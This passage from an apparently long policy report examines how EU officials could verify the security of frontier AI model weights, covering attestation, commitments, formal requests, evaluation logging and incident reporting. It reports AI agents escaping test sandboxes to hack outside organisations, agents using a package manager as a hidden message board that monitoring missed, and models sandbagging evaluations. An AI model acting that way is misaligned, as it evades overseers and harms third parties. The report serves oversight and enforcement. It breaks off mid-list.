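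The official doesn't yet know whether the approved software protects the weights. If it allows an administrator to copy them, the check will still succeed. Someone independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. The official also needs an independent count of the machines, because a server that never responds won't appear among the failures.

A more basic difficulty is that the provider, or its data centre, physically controls the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than about $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. Someone with such a key can forge attestations. Attestation is therefore good evidence for ruling out outside intruders and honest mistakes, but weaker evidence if the official suspects the provider itself. A site visit would help, since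 the attack requires a device between the processor and its memory.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses attestation to let a user's device check the servers running Gemini models before sending them private data. A regulator would need the same technique, but this service uses it to protect users' data, so the service isn't evidence of how Google guards its model weights.

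### Committing to a document without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider prove later that a document existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

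Let *m* be the document, *r* a long random number that the provider keeps secret, and *H* the hash function. The provider sends the AI Office

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

To reveal the document later, the provider hands over *r* and *m*. The official computes the fingerprint herself and compares it with *c*.

The random number *r* matters most for short documents. Suppose *m* is the line "alert at 50 gigabytes a day" and the provider leaves out *r*. A thief who steals *c* and guesses the wording can try every number from 1 to 1,000 and find the right one in well under a second. If *r* is 256 random bits, the thief would also have to guess *r*, which is infeasible.

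Commitments suit unrepaired findings particularly well. On the day it submits the Model Report, the provider of Model X sends the AI Office a 256-bit fingerprint of the full technical list of three flaws. A thief who broke into the AI Office at this point would find only the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the flaws. After the repairs, the provider shows the official the list, and she can confirm that the company knew about each flaw when it submitted the report, rated its severity honestly, and didn't later rewrite the description to make the flaw look minor.

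A provider can also commit to all 400 entries in its register and reveal only some of them. It hashes each entry together with a separate random number, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains. The official receives that fingerprint before choosing 20 entries to inspect. To prove that an entry was in the register, the provider reveals the entry, its random number and at most nine other fingerprints, since nine rounds of pairing are enough for up to 512 entries. If 40 of the 400 entries were false, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

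The official still has to compare those 20 entries with the real machines, because a commitment fixes a document's contents but doesn't show that they are true. A commitment also can't reveal a copy of the weights that the company never registered. And a company could commit to two versions of a report and later reveal the more flattering one, so the official should record what each fingerprint is for when she receives it.

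The method costs almost nothing, but it fails if the file changes at all. If an employee opens the document in a newer word processor and saves it, the file may change invisibly, and the fingerprint will then no longer match. The provider should store the exact original file and *r* together in two places, and check once a year that both copies still produce *c*.

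## Answering formal requests and hosting a Commission evaluation

Until the European Commission makes a formal request, a provider can choose whether to send a document or just show it. After that, the Commission decides what it needs and by when, and it can fine a provider that refuses or answers badly.

### From an informal question to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out what the Commission can demand, and Article 101 sets out the fines.

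| Step | What the Commission can ask for | What a refusal can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal exchange | Anything the provider is willing to discuss | A formal request |
| Structured dialogue | An account of internal testing, safeguards and procedures | A formal request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The model's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | A fine |
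| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | A fine |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Risk reduction, limits on availability, withdrawal or recall | A fine |

The Commission can sometimes evaluate a model without first requesting information. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, but it may, without an earlier request, evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, would usually trigger this second kind of evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

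The structured dialogue is optional for the AI Office. BSA (2026), a software lobby group whose members include OpenAI, wanted it to be compulsory before any demand for access, but the final regulation did not adopt this. A provider can still ask for one. The dialogue is a good time to propose supervised screen access or a site visit, because a later decision on access will set the terms.

As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but this clause doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. If the Commission wanted the provider of Model X to add a monthly alert for slow transfers, it would have to use a different clause. That clause requires an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, so worrying written answers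 wouldn't be enough. The Commission could still restrict the model or seek a fine, but for an ordinary repair it may need either an evaluation or the provider's cooperation. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, said the office could restrict a model's availability in extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Restricting availability is a poor remedy for weak security, because the weights stay on the company's servers and can still be stolen.

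The same problem affects interim measures. Article 5 of the 2026 procedural regulation lets the Commission order these before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. The only example it gives is keeping a model off the market. If any employee could copy Model X's weights, an order to move them to isolated storage would do more good. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from a technology industry association, argued that the Act gives no such power over models and that providers should at least have a right to be heard first. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, supported the power and asked for it to continue after proceedings open. The final text follows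 neither suggestion, so a court may have to decide whether the power is valid.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The draft had allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence. Three weeks is too short to run a red-team exercise, so a provider that wants to answer with test results needs to have them already.

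### Penalties for a bad answer

A provider can be fined as much for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as for having inadequate security. The maximum for either is normally 3% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act treats misleading answers more leniently, with a maximum of 1%, compared with 6% for breaking its main rules.

The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Article 101 doesn't expressly limit the penalty for misleading information to replies under Article 91, so the Commission might argue that the penalty covers Model Reports and informal answers too. It makes sense to check those as carefully as formal replies.

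"Incomplete" is the most awkward of the three adjectives for a company trying to protect its defences. If the Commission asks for a list of every location that stores Model X's weights, the number 400 is not a complete answer. The provider should propose a substitute before the deadline, pointing out that Article 78 limits requests to what is strictly necessary. It can also ask for more time, provided it gives reasons before the deadline expires. Its reply might read:

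> In Question 7, the Commission asks for every location that stores Model X's weights. On 1 September 2026 there were 412, excluding employee laptops, which the weekly scan does not cover. The company has left out the locations' names because they would show a thief where to go. The AI Office may choose any 20 entries and inspect them within ten working days. The company will send the full list if the Commission still considers it necessary.

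This reply states what is missing, so it is hard to call misleading. The Commission could still treat the reply as a failure to comply, so the provider should get written agreement to the substitute before relying on it. If the Commission insists on the list, the provider has to send it or risk a fine.

A figure can also turn out to be wrong after somebody has checked it. For example, a provider might report that its scan covers 98% of storage, and then an engineer finds a forgotten server room that brings the figure down to 91%. The Act doesn't promise immunity for correcting a mistake, but the Commission must consider an infringement's gravity and duration when it sets a fine. Correcting the figure the next day is therefore much safer than waiting for somebody to ask. The provider should also record who supplied each figure and from which system, to help show that an error wasn't negligent.

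### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reported that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request for information, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Only a formal decision compels it to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and only then considers a fine. But Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, and it obliges the provider to supply the information. A company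 that ignored the first request because it was called "simple" would be taking a considerable risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission asked companies about cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, mainly to learn how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

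A signatory's Model Report should already contain most of the answer to questions about theft by people. Questions about a model escaping are harder to answer, because describing a sandbox doesn't show that a model can't get out of it. For Model X, a useful reply would give the results of repeated escape tests and explain what the company changed afterwards.

Reports differ on how many companies had to answer. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv connected the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright, and quoted Virkkunen as saying that the security request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Mätzler's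 account could reconcile the two reports. If the Office sent a general request to all 30 or so companies and added the Article 55 questions only for systemic-risk models, far fewer than 30 had to explain how they protect their weights. The drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers of such models is consistent with this.

Virkkunen's explanation also suggests that informal cooperation can spare a provider a formal request. The cooperation has to be good enough, though. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents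 insufficient.

No formal proceedings had opened by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc dated the requests for those replies to October, which would make them separate from the August requests, but it is unclear from the earlier reports whether they were.

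### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Lawyers dispute the Commission's power to investigate these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, and compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

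Scannell's reading of the exemption is the more straightforward one. But if the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission could do nothing about a company that left an unreleased model on a poorly secured server, even though a thief might prefer that model to any on the market. Under the Commission's own guidance, a provider's duties begin with the pre-training run, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad exemption.

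The dispute may matter less for questions about theft than for questions about escapes. A provider with one model on the market and another in testing will often keep both in the same storage, behind the same access controls. Evidence about that storage concerns the released model, so the exemption gives the provider little reason to withhold it. If a system holds only unreleased models, the provider can state its legal objection and answer anyway, or refuse and accept that a court may disagree. Omitting the system without saying so would be the worst choice, because the reply would look complete when it isn't.

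### What access an evaluation can include

Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, and customers' software already reaches most models through one. Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation goes much further and allows access to the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's employees can reach. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model.

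Industry groups wanted a shorter list. BSA asked the Commission to remove model weights from it, arguing that the regulation would otherwise require access that security rules require companies to restrict, and that other governments might copy the requirement. It also pointed out that the Code lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the company's premises or in secure hardware. CCIA Europe wanted any access beyond an API to be a last resort.

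Uuk defended the broad list because evaluators who can only send questions to a model may not notice if it deliberately performs badly, a behaviour known as sandbagging. He cited METR's warning that its test of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to sandbagging. He also wanted evaluators to have versions without safeguards, to measure what the model can do. The final regulation doesn't name these versions, but employee-level access would include any that employees can use.

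The argument for giving evaluators the weights is strong when the Commission wants to know how a model behaves, but weak when it wants to know whether somebody could steal the model, because evaluators can check who is able to open the weights file without opening it themselves. The final text gives a provider some basis for making this distinction because it requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", words that PPC Land's account of the draft doesn't include.

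Evaluators who do need the weights can run their experiments on the provider's machines, as the provider's own researchers do, without taking a copy. The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means and conditions of access, so the provider should ask for a condition that no copy of the weights leaves its systems. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but has to comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

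The provider may not be able to grant all this access alone. BSA noted that many models run on rented infrastructure, where the provider has no right to let officials in. It proposed limiting the duty to infrastructure the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for hosting companies, but the final text includes neither. If Model X runs in a rented data centre, its provider should amend the rental contract to allow access before the Commission asks for it. Article 2 also requires providers to remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and a hosting company's refusal could easily look like one.

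### The conflict over logs

Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk welcomed the provision because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model to pass them.

The draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging. CCIA Europe objected that companies also use logging to document access and notice intruders, so switching it off conflicts with their duty under Article 55(1)(d) to secure the model. BSA added that without logs, a provider can't verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. The final text refers only to disabling logging, which suggests that a company may keep the software installed and switch it on again afterwards.

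If the Commission's evaluators receive an account that can read Model X's weights, and the provider stops recording the account's activity for two weeks, a criminal who steals the evaluators' password could use the account unobserved. At the capped rate of one megabyte per second, the criminal could copy about 1.2 terabytes in that time, which is more than the whole weights file. The alerts at 50 gigabytes a day and 100 gigabytes a month wouldn't help if they depend on the missing records. The provider might also have to lift the cap, because the Commission may specify a minimum throughput for its evaluation.

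Logging everything also creates a problem. If the evaluators ask Model X ten thousand questions about making a pathogen, the provider could use the logs to train the next version to give harmless answers to exactly those questions. The Commission would then be measuring how well the provider had prepared the model for the test.

The two needs are easier to reconcile when the Commission tests a model's behaviour than when it tests the company's security. Prompt logs reveal methods for testing behaviour but hardly ever reveal a theft in progress. In a security evaluation, the same record can reveal both the test method and a theft. For example, an evaluator might make an unregistered copy of a dummy weights file to see whether the weekly scan finds it. The log entry for that copy would reveal the test, and a thief's copy would leave the same kind of entry.

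However, the Commission has its own reason to leave logs running during a security evaluation. With the logs off, it can't test whether the security team would notice an intruder, which is one of the main things it needs to know.

### A possible arrangement for the logs

The following arrangement is this report's own analysis, building on CCIA Europe's suggestion of controlled evaluation environments and BSA's suggestion of a jointly agreed logging protocol. Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation describes the arrangement.

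For a test of behaviour, the provider would run Model X on separate machines with no connection to its main storage. It would treat each kind of record according to what the record reveals:

| Record | What it reveals about the evaluation | What it reveals about an intruder | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and answers | Nearly everything | Misuse of the model, but rarely theft | Off |
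| Logins, by time and machine | Working hours and the size of the team | Use of a stolen password | On, visible to the provider |
| Amount of data leaving | Almost nothing | Theft of the weights | On, visible to the provider |
| Files opened and commands run | Which features the evaluators are studying | What he is looking for and how he moves | On, but sealed |

A sealed log is one that the machine encrypts as it writes. The Commission and an independent custodian would each hold half of the key, so neither could read the log alone and the provider couldn't read it at all. A program on the machine would check each entry before sealing it and raise an alarm for events that both sides had listed in advance, such as an attempt to copy the weights. The provider would learn from the alarm that something had happened but wouldn't see what the evaluators had typed.

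The limit on outgoing data can be tight without hindering the evaluators. A million answers of 2,000 words each, at about six characters a word, come to roughly 12 gigabytes. If the provider allowed 20 gigabytes for the whole evaluation, a thief could take at most 2% of a one-terabyte file, or 8% after compressing it to a quarter of its size.

If the outflow alarm goes off, at any hour, the provider should be able to cut the connection immediately and explain later, because a theft can't be undone, while a false alarm only delays the evaluators by a few hours. A provider could abuse this power to disrupt an inconvenient test, so it should have to report every interruption to the Commission within an hour. The two key holders could then open the relevant part of the sealed log to check whether the interruption was justified.

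Ordinary logging would stay on during a security evaluation. Limiting who knows about the evaluation would keep it secret, as in the exercises for banks. Only three or four people at the provider would know which accounts belong to the evaluators, and the security team would treat every alert as real.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The separate machines hold another copy of the weights, possibly without safeguards, and the provider must register, guard and later delete it. The provider also controls the hardware and could secretly record the prompts. Hardware attestation makes this harder but not impossible. The Commission can also refuse the arrangement. The provider's best argument is that Article 2(3) applies only "to the extent necessary", and switching off a log isn't necessary if a sealed one protects the evaluation just as well.

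If the Commission insists anyway, the provider should ask it to name the accounts, logs and dates in writing, and should record its objection. The Commission could hardly fine the provider for obeying a specific order, but the provider would still be responsible for every account the order didn't cover.

### The experts who may do the work

The AI Office will probably need outside help. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people there work on AI safety, and only some of them can be network security specialists. Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through a procurement procedure, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

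CCIA Europe disliked the last option because the panel can also issue the alert that leads to an evaluation, so the same people might raise a suspicion and then judge whether it was right. The final regulation kept that option. Panel members have at least signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

The Commission judges an expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests, a requirement that Uuk had asked for and the draft lacked. The scientific panel's rules, on EUR-Lex, call for its members' declarations to be public. If the same applies to appointed experts, a provider can read an expert's declaration before deciding whether to object.

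Uuk compared the 12 months with the European Medicines Agency's three-year period for employment in the pharmaceutical industry. He still proposed letting people with recent ties to AI companies serve until August 2028, because few others know enough. He also wanted to bar experts from working for a provider of general-purpose models for 12 months after an appointment. The final text has no such ban, so appointed experts, like the outsiders who read the Commission's file, could move to a competitor.

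One expert may also evaluate several competing companies. CCIA Europe warned that this could spread trade secrets and lead to uniform advice, so that a single mistake would weaken everyone's security. The regulation only requires the Commission to consider an expert's earlier appointments. Strictly banning experts from evaluating competitors would probably do more harm than good while qualified people are so scarce, and an expert who has seen how several companies guard their weights can more easily notice when another does it badly.

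Article 78 and the EU's rules on professional secrecy require experts to keep what they learn confidential. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, information security protocols, and the expert must maintain appropriate ones throughout. CCIA Europe wanted adequate protocols to be a strict condition of appointment, but under the current text the Commission could find an expert's protection weak and still appoint them. A university researcher who kept notes about Model X on a personal laptop would be a much easier target than the provider, so the provider should offer company laptops that never leave the building.

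A provider may submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert lacks the required expertise, independence or ability to work diligently and objectively. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, but it doesn't have to, and nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while it decides. The Commission may also dismiss an expert for poor information security, but this is a separate ground, so a provider that learns of a security problem should cite that ground when reporting it.

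### Whether Article 92 permits a penetration test

Article 92 doesn't mention penetration tests, audits or inspections of premises. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, is much more explicit. Its Article 32 lists the powers national authorities must have over "essential entities", which include large cloud and data-centre companies.

| Power | NIS2 Directive, Article 32 | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
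| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting premises | Yes, including random checks | Not mentioned |
| Ordering a security audit | Yes: regular, targeted or after an incident | Not mentioned |
| Scanning systems for flaws | Yes, with the company's cooperation where necessary | Not mentioned |
| Requesting documents and evidence | Yes, including audit results and the evidence behind them | Yes |
| Access to an AI model | Not mentioned | Yes |

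Lawmakers adopted NIS2 two years before the AI Act, so they knew how to write such powers. Article 92 doesn't include them, which suggests that it covers examining a model but not attacking the company that owns it. The wording also suggests this, since it refers to access that the provider grants, and a penetration tester tries to get in without being given access.

There is a reasonable argument for evaluating more than the model's answers. One purpose of an evaluation is to check compliance with the Act, including the duty to secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and evaluators cannot check that duty from the model's answers alone. Article 2 of the procedural regulation also allows access to the hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, which is where testers start when they assume an attacker has already got in.

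An implementing regulation can explain a power in the Act but can't create a new one, so whether Article 92 covers a test depends largely on what the evaluators do. They can probably read the access rules on Model X's storage. They can probably also log in with an ordinary employee's account and see whether it opens a dummy weights file, because this only uses access that the provider has granted. It is doubtful that they can exploit a flaw to go beyond the account's permissions. Tricking employees or entering a data centre in disguise seems to fall outside Article 92. EU countries must criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems, and the United States, where many of the servers are, has its own law against it, so experts who went ahead without clear consent could face prosecution.

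Even the powers in NIS2 don't extend to a covert red-team exercise, and the directive doesn't name AI developers among the entities it covers. A company that offers its model over the internet might count as a cloud service provider, though this is debatable. If the data centre that holds Model X's weights belongs to an essential entity, a national authority could order an audit there. The AI Office could then use Article 91 to ask Model X's provider for any of the results it has received.

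The simplest solution is for the provider and the AI Office to agree on a penetration test, with signed rules of engagement, a dummy target and testers whom both accept. The hosting company can sign as well. A provider might agree because the alternative could be an evaluation on the Commission's terms, possibly with logging switched off. The AI Office also benefits, because nobody can later argue in court that it had no right to the results.

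## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An official has to decide whether the audit reports, test results and replies to formal requests show adequate protection. Neither the AI Act nor the Code prescribes a method for this. The five steps below are one reasonable way to do it.

### Weighing the evidence

The official first checks that the claim fits the model. The more a stolen copy could do, the stronger the attackers who would want one, so the Security Goal should rise with the model's capabilities. Measure 7.3 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out everything it can do. The second case is closer to the risk from a stolen copy, because a thief can remove the safeguards. The signatory must also describe how its next models may differ, so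 the official can see whether the current goal will soon be too low.

She then splits the claim into parts and writes the evidence for each part beside it. A document counts as evidence for a part only if its scope covers that part.

The third step is to rank the evidence by independence and directness. Independence depends on who produced the evidence and who chose to submit it. Directness depends on whether the evidence records what is being claimed, on the real system and during the period in question.

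| | Indirect | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the provider | A policy that requires two approvals | The storage system's log of who opened the weights |
| From an outsider | An auditor's confirmation that the policy exists | An auditor's trace of every log entry to an approval |

The evidence at the bottom right is the strongest. If she can have only one of the provider's log and the auditor's confirmation of the policy, the log is usually more useful because somebody can check it later.

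Fourth, she looks for gaps. Some are obvious because only a description supports part of the claim. Others are harder to see because several pieces of evidence share an assumption. If the auditor, the testers and the weekly scan all worked from the company's own list of servers, none of them checked a server the company forgot to list.

Finally, she decides what else to request. An item that couldn't change her verdict, whatever it contained, only adds to what a thief could steal. For the rest, a rough calculation helps. Let *s* be the chance she gives to the protection being sound, and *d* the chance that a check would expose it if it were weak. Assuming the check never faults sound protection, a clean result raises her estimate to

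*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the model is well protected, and a check has a 30% chance, *d*, of exposing weak protection. A clean result would raise her confidence to 59%. A second clean result from the same kind of check, even a fully independent one, would raise it only to 67%. A single clean result from a check with a *d* of 80% would raise it from 50% to 83%. She can only guess at *d*, but the guess is good enough to show when repeating the same test would add little. Among the items that could change her mind, she should ask for the one that would help an attacker least.

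### A worked case

The provider of Model Z is invented, as are all the details of its evidence. It makes this claim:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, neither an outside group of the kind the Code describes nor an employee acting alone could have copied the complete weights of any version of Model Z.

The provider supports the claim with a full description of its security measures and a SOC 2 Type II report that covers the same six months but not the training cluster. It also provides the results of a two-week penetration test of the storage software, which found nothing, and a one-page summary of a red-team exercise in May. The summary lists two findings, both fixed on 12 June: a program's account could read the weights without a second person's approval, and the alert for large transfers went to a mailbox that nobody read.

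The Security Goal leaves out state attackers because several rivals have more capable models that a state would rather steal. The official can accept that reason for now. But the Model Report also describes a stronger model due in four months, and the reason may no longer hold once that model is released.

| Part of the claim | Evidence beyond the description | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders can't get into production storage | SOC 2 report, penetration test | Fairly well supported, apart from the program's account |
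| Outsiders can't get into the training cluster | None | Not shown |
| The security team would stop a theft in time | Red-team summary | False until 12 June, unknown since |
| No single employee can copy the weights | SOC 2 report, red-team summary | Probably false until 12 June, unknown since |

The two repaired findings matter more than the clean test. A repair protects the weights only from the date it is made, but the claim covers the whole period from January. Anyone who controlled that program could have read the weights for more than five months, so the provider has to correct the claim or show that no employee could have controlled the program alone. The finding also weakens the SOC 2 report, because the auditor evidently checked approvals and missed an account for which nobody had requested approval.

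The clean penetration test adds little, because two testers spent two weeks on one piece of software. The largest gap is the lack of evidence about the training cluster. Training saves complete copies of the weights at intervals, including versions without safeguards, and the cluster needs fast connections. If data could leave the cluster at 100 megabytes per second, an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte file in under three hours.

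The official should request two further items:

1. An auditor's check of the training cluster. He traces every reading of the weights over three months to an approved person or program, and tests whether anything limits outgoing transfers. She receives the number of accounts with access, the number of unexplained readings and the result of the transfer test. The account names stay with the company.
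2. The red team's timeline, with a retest of both repairs by the original testers. The timeline should include their starting access, any help they received, when the security team first noticed them and how much of the dummy file got out. The two known flaws are closed, so the details would be of little use to a thief.

She doesn't need the full network diagram or the alert settings, and a second test of the storage software would hardly move her. Her note for the file might read:

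> The evidence provisionally supports the claim for production storage from 12 June, subject to the retest. The claim appears to be wrong for the period before that date, and the provider should correct it. The evidence does not show that the claim holds for the training cluster. Both further items are due by 30 September. This assessment lapses when the provider releases a more capable model or moves the weights.

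The cluster may be secure even if the finding is "not shown", and it could even be the best-guarded place in the company. The gap in the evidence is enough reason to question the provider, but the Commission would have to establish an infringement before it could impose a fine. If the auditor finds even one reading that nobody can explain, she should treat it as a possible theft and ask whether the provider has reported it.

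### Incident reports

Model Z's provider chose everything in that file. The provider also writes incident reports, but events determine when they are due.

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has five days to send an initial report if its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of weights. The five days start when the signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

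The Code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets make sense only if the drafters also meant thefts by people. If criminals copy Model X's weights with a stolen password, a lawyer could still argue that the model was stolen but wasn't "involved" in causing the breach. A provider that relied on that argument to keep quiet would be taking a large risk.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The root cause analysis, which an official judging the defences most wants, can come later. If a company discovers a theft on 1 March and resolves the incident on 1 June, the initial report is due by 6 March and the next by 3 April, with further ones at least every four weeks. The final report, which must include the root cause, isn't due until 31 July. The intermediate reports should contain whatever the company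 knows when it writes them, so the official can fairly ask for a provisional analysis in April.

A break-in that the security team stops halfway may never be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to such near misses. It also recommends mandatory independent investigation of the most serious cases, which the EU rules don't require, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Near-miss reports would be the most useful addition to security evidence, because they show how defences perform against real attackers before any loss occurs.

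### Tips from employees

People who work with a provider can also report possible violations securely through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. The Office will treat the information confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer could use the tool to report that colleagues had switched off the second approval for a month, which management's documents are unlikely to mention.

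Measure 8.3 lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as only one of several example signs of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law applies separately. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting thought the existing legal protections were limited. In 2025, they asked for a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and fixed response times.

A tip is independent of management, but it may be mistaken, out of date or motivated by a grudge. The official needs a record that would exist if the tip were true, and she has to ask for it without exposing the source. If the tip concerns March, she can request every change to the approval settings from January to June, preferably as part of a longer list of routine questions. She also has to keep the tip secure, because it may include details that the company kept out of its Model Report, such as server names or an unfixed flaw.

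### The summer 2026 incidents

AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July (OECD, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before anyone outside OpenAI knew which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026).

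The AI Office heard about both cases early. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that each company had informed the Commission before going public. Whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit depends on when it learned its models were involved. If that was 16 July or later, a report by 21 July was in time.

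Independent researchers made two other OpenAI cases public. In one, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit.

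In the other, agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. About two weeks later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. TNW's version is somewhat more convincing because it names the spokesperson, but the conflict shows how little outsiders can check.

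Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, pointed out that the attack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, isn't binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argued that the Act's exemption for testing before release probably covers the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered it reportable but warned that future incidents may not be.

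The exemption looks weaker in this case because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the small-business association DIGITAL SME noted. OpenAI has also signed the Code, which seems the firmer basis for signatories because its reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security in response. The first question suggests that the Office doesn't assume it has heard of every case.

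### What an escape reveals about theft

An agent can escape its sandbox without getting near its own weights. Agents usually run on one machine and send requests to a model on another, so an agent can reach the open internet while the weights file stays behind all its defences. The attack on Hugging Face therefore doesn't show that somebody could have stolen OpenAI's models.

It does bear on two parts of a security claim. One concerns insiders, which under the Code include AI models. If any of the secrets that the agents reportedly reached inside OpenAI's systems could open the weights storage, the escape could easily have become a theft of the weights.

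The evidence also needs to cover detection. Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, described agents that used an internal package manager, a tool for distributing code, as a shared message board. The company's monitoring missed this, and staff discovered it about two months later through an unrelated outage. They removed the board, and a model rebuilt it within two days. A developer may monitor its agents separately from its weights storage, but an official has reason to ask whether the same team and alerts cover both.

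After an escape, the official could put four questions to any provider:

- Did the agent's machine have a network path to stored weights?
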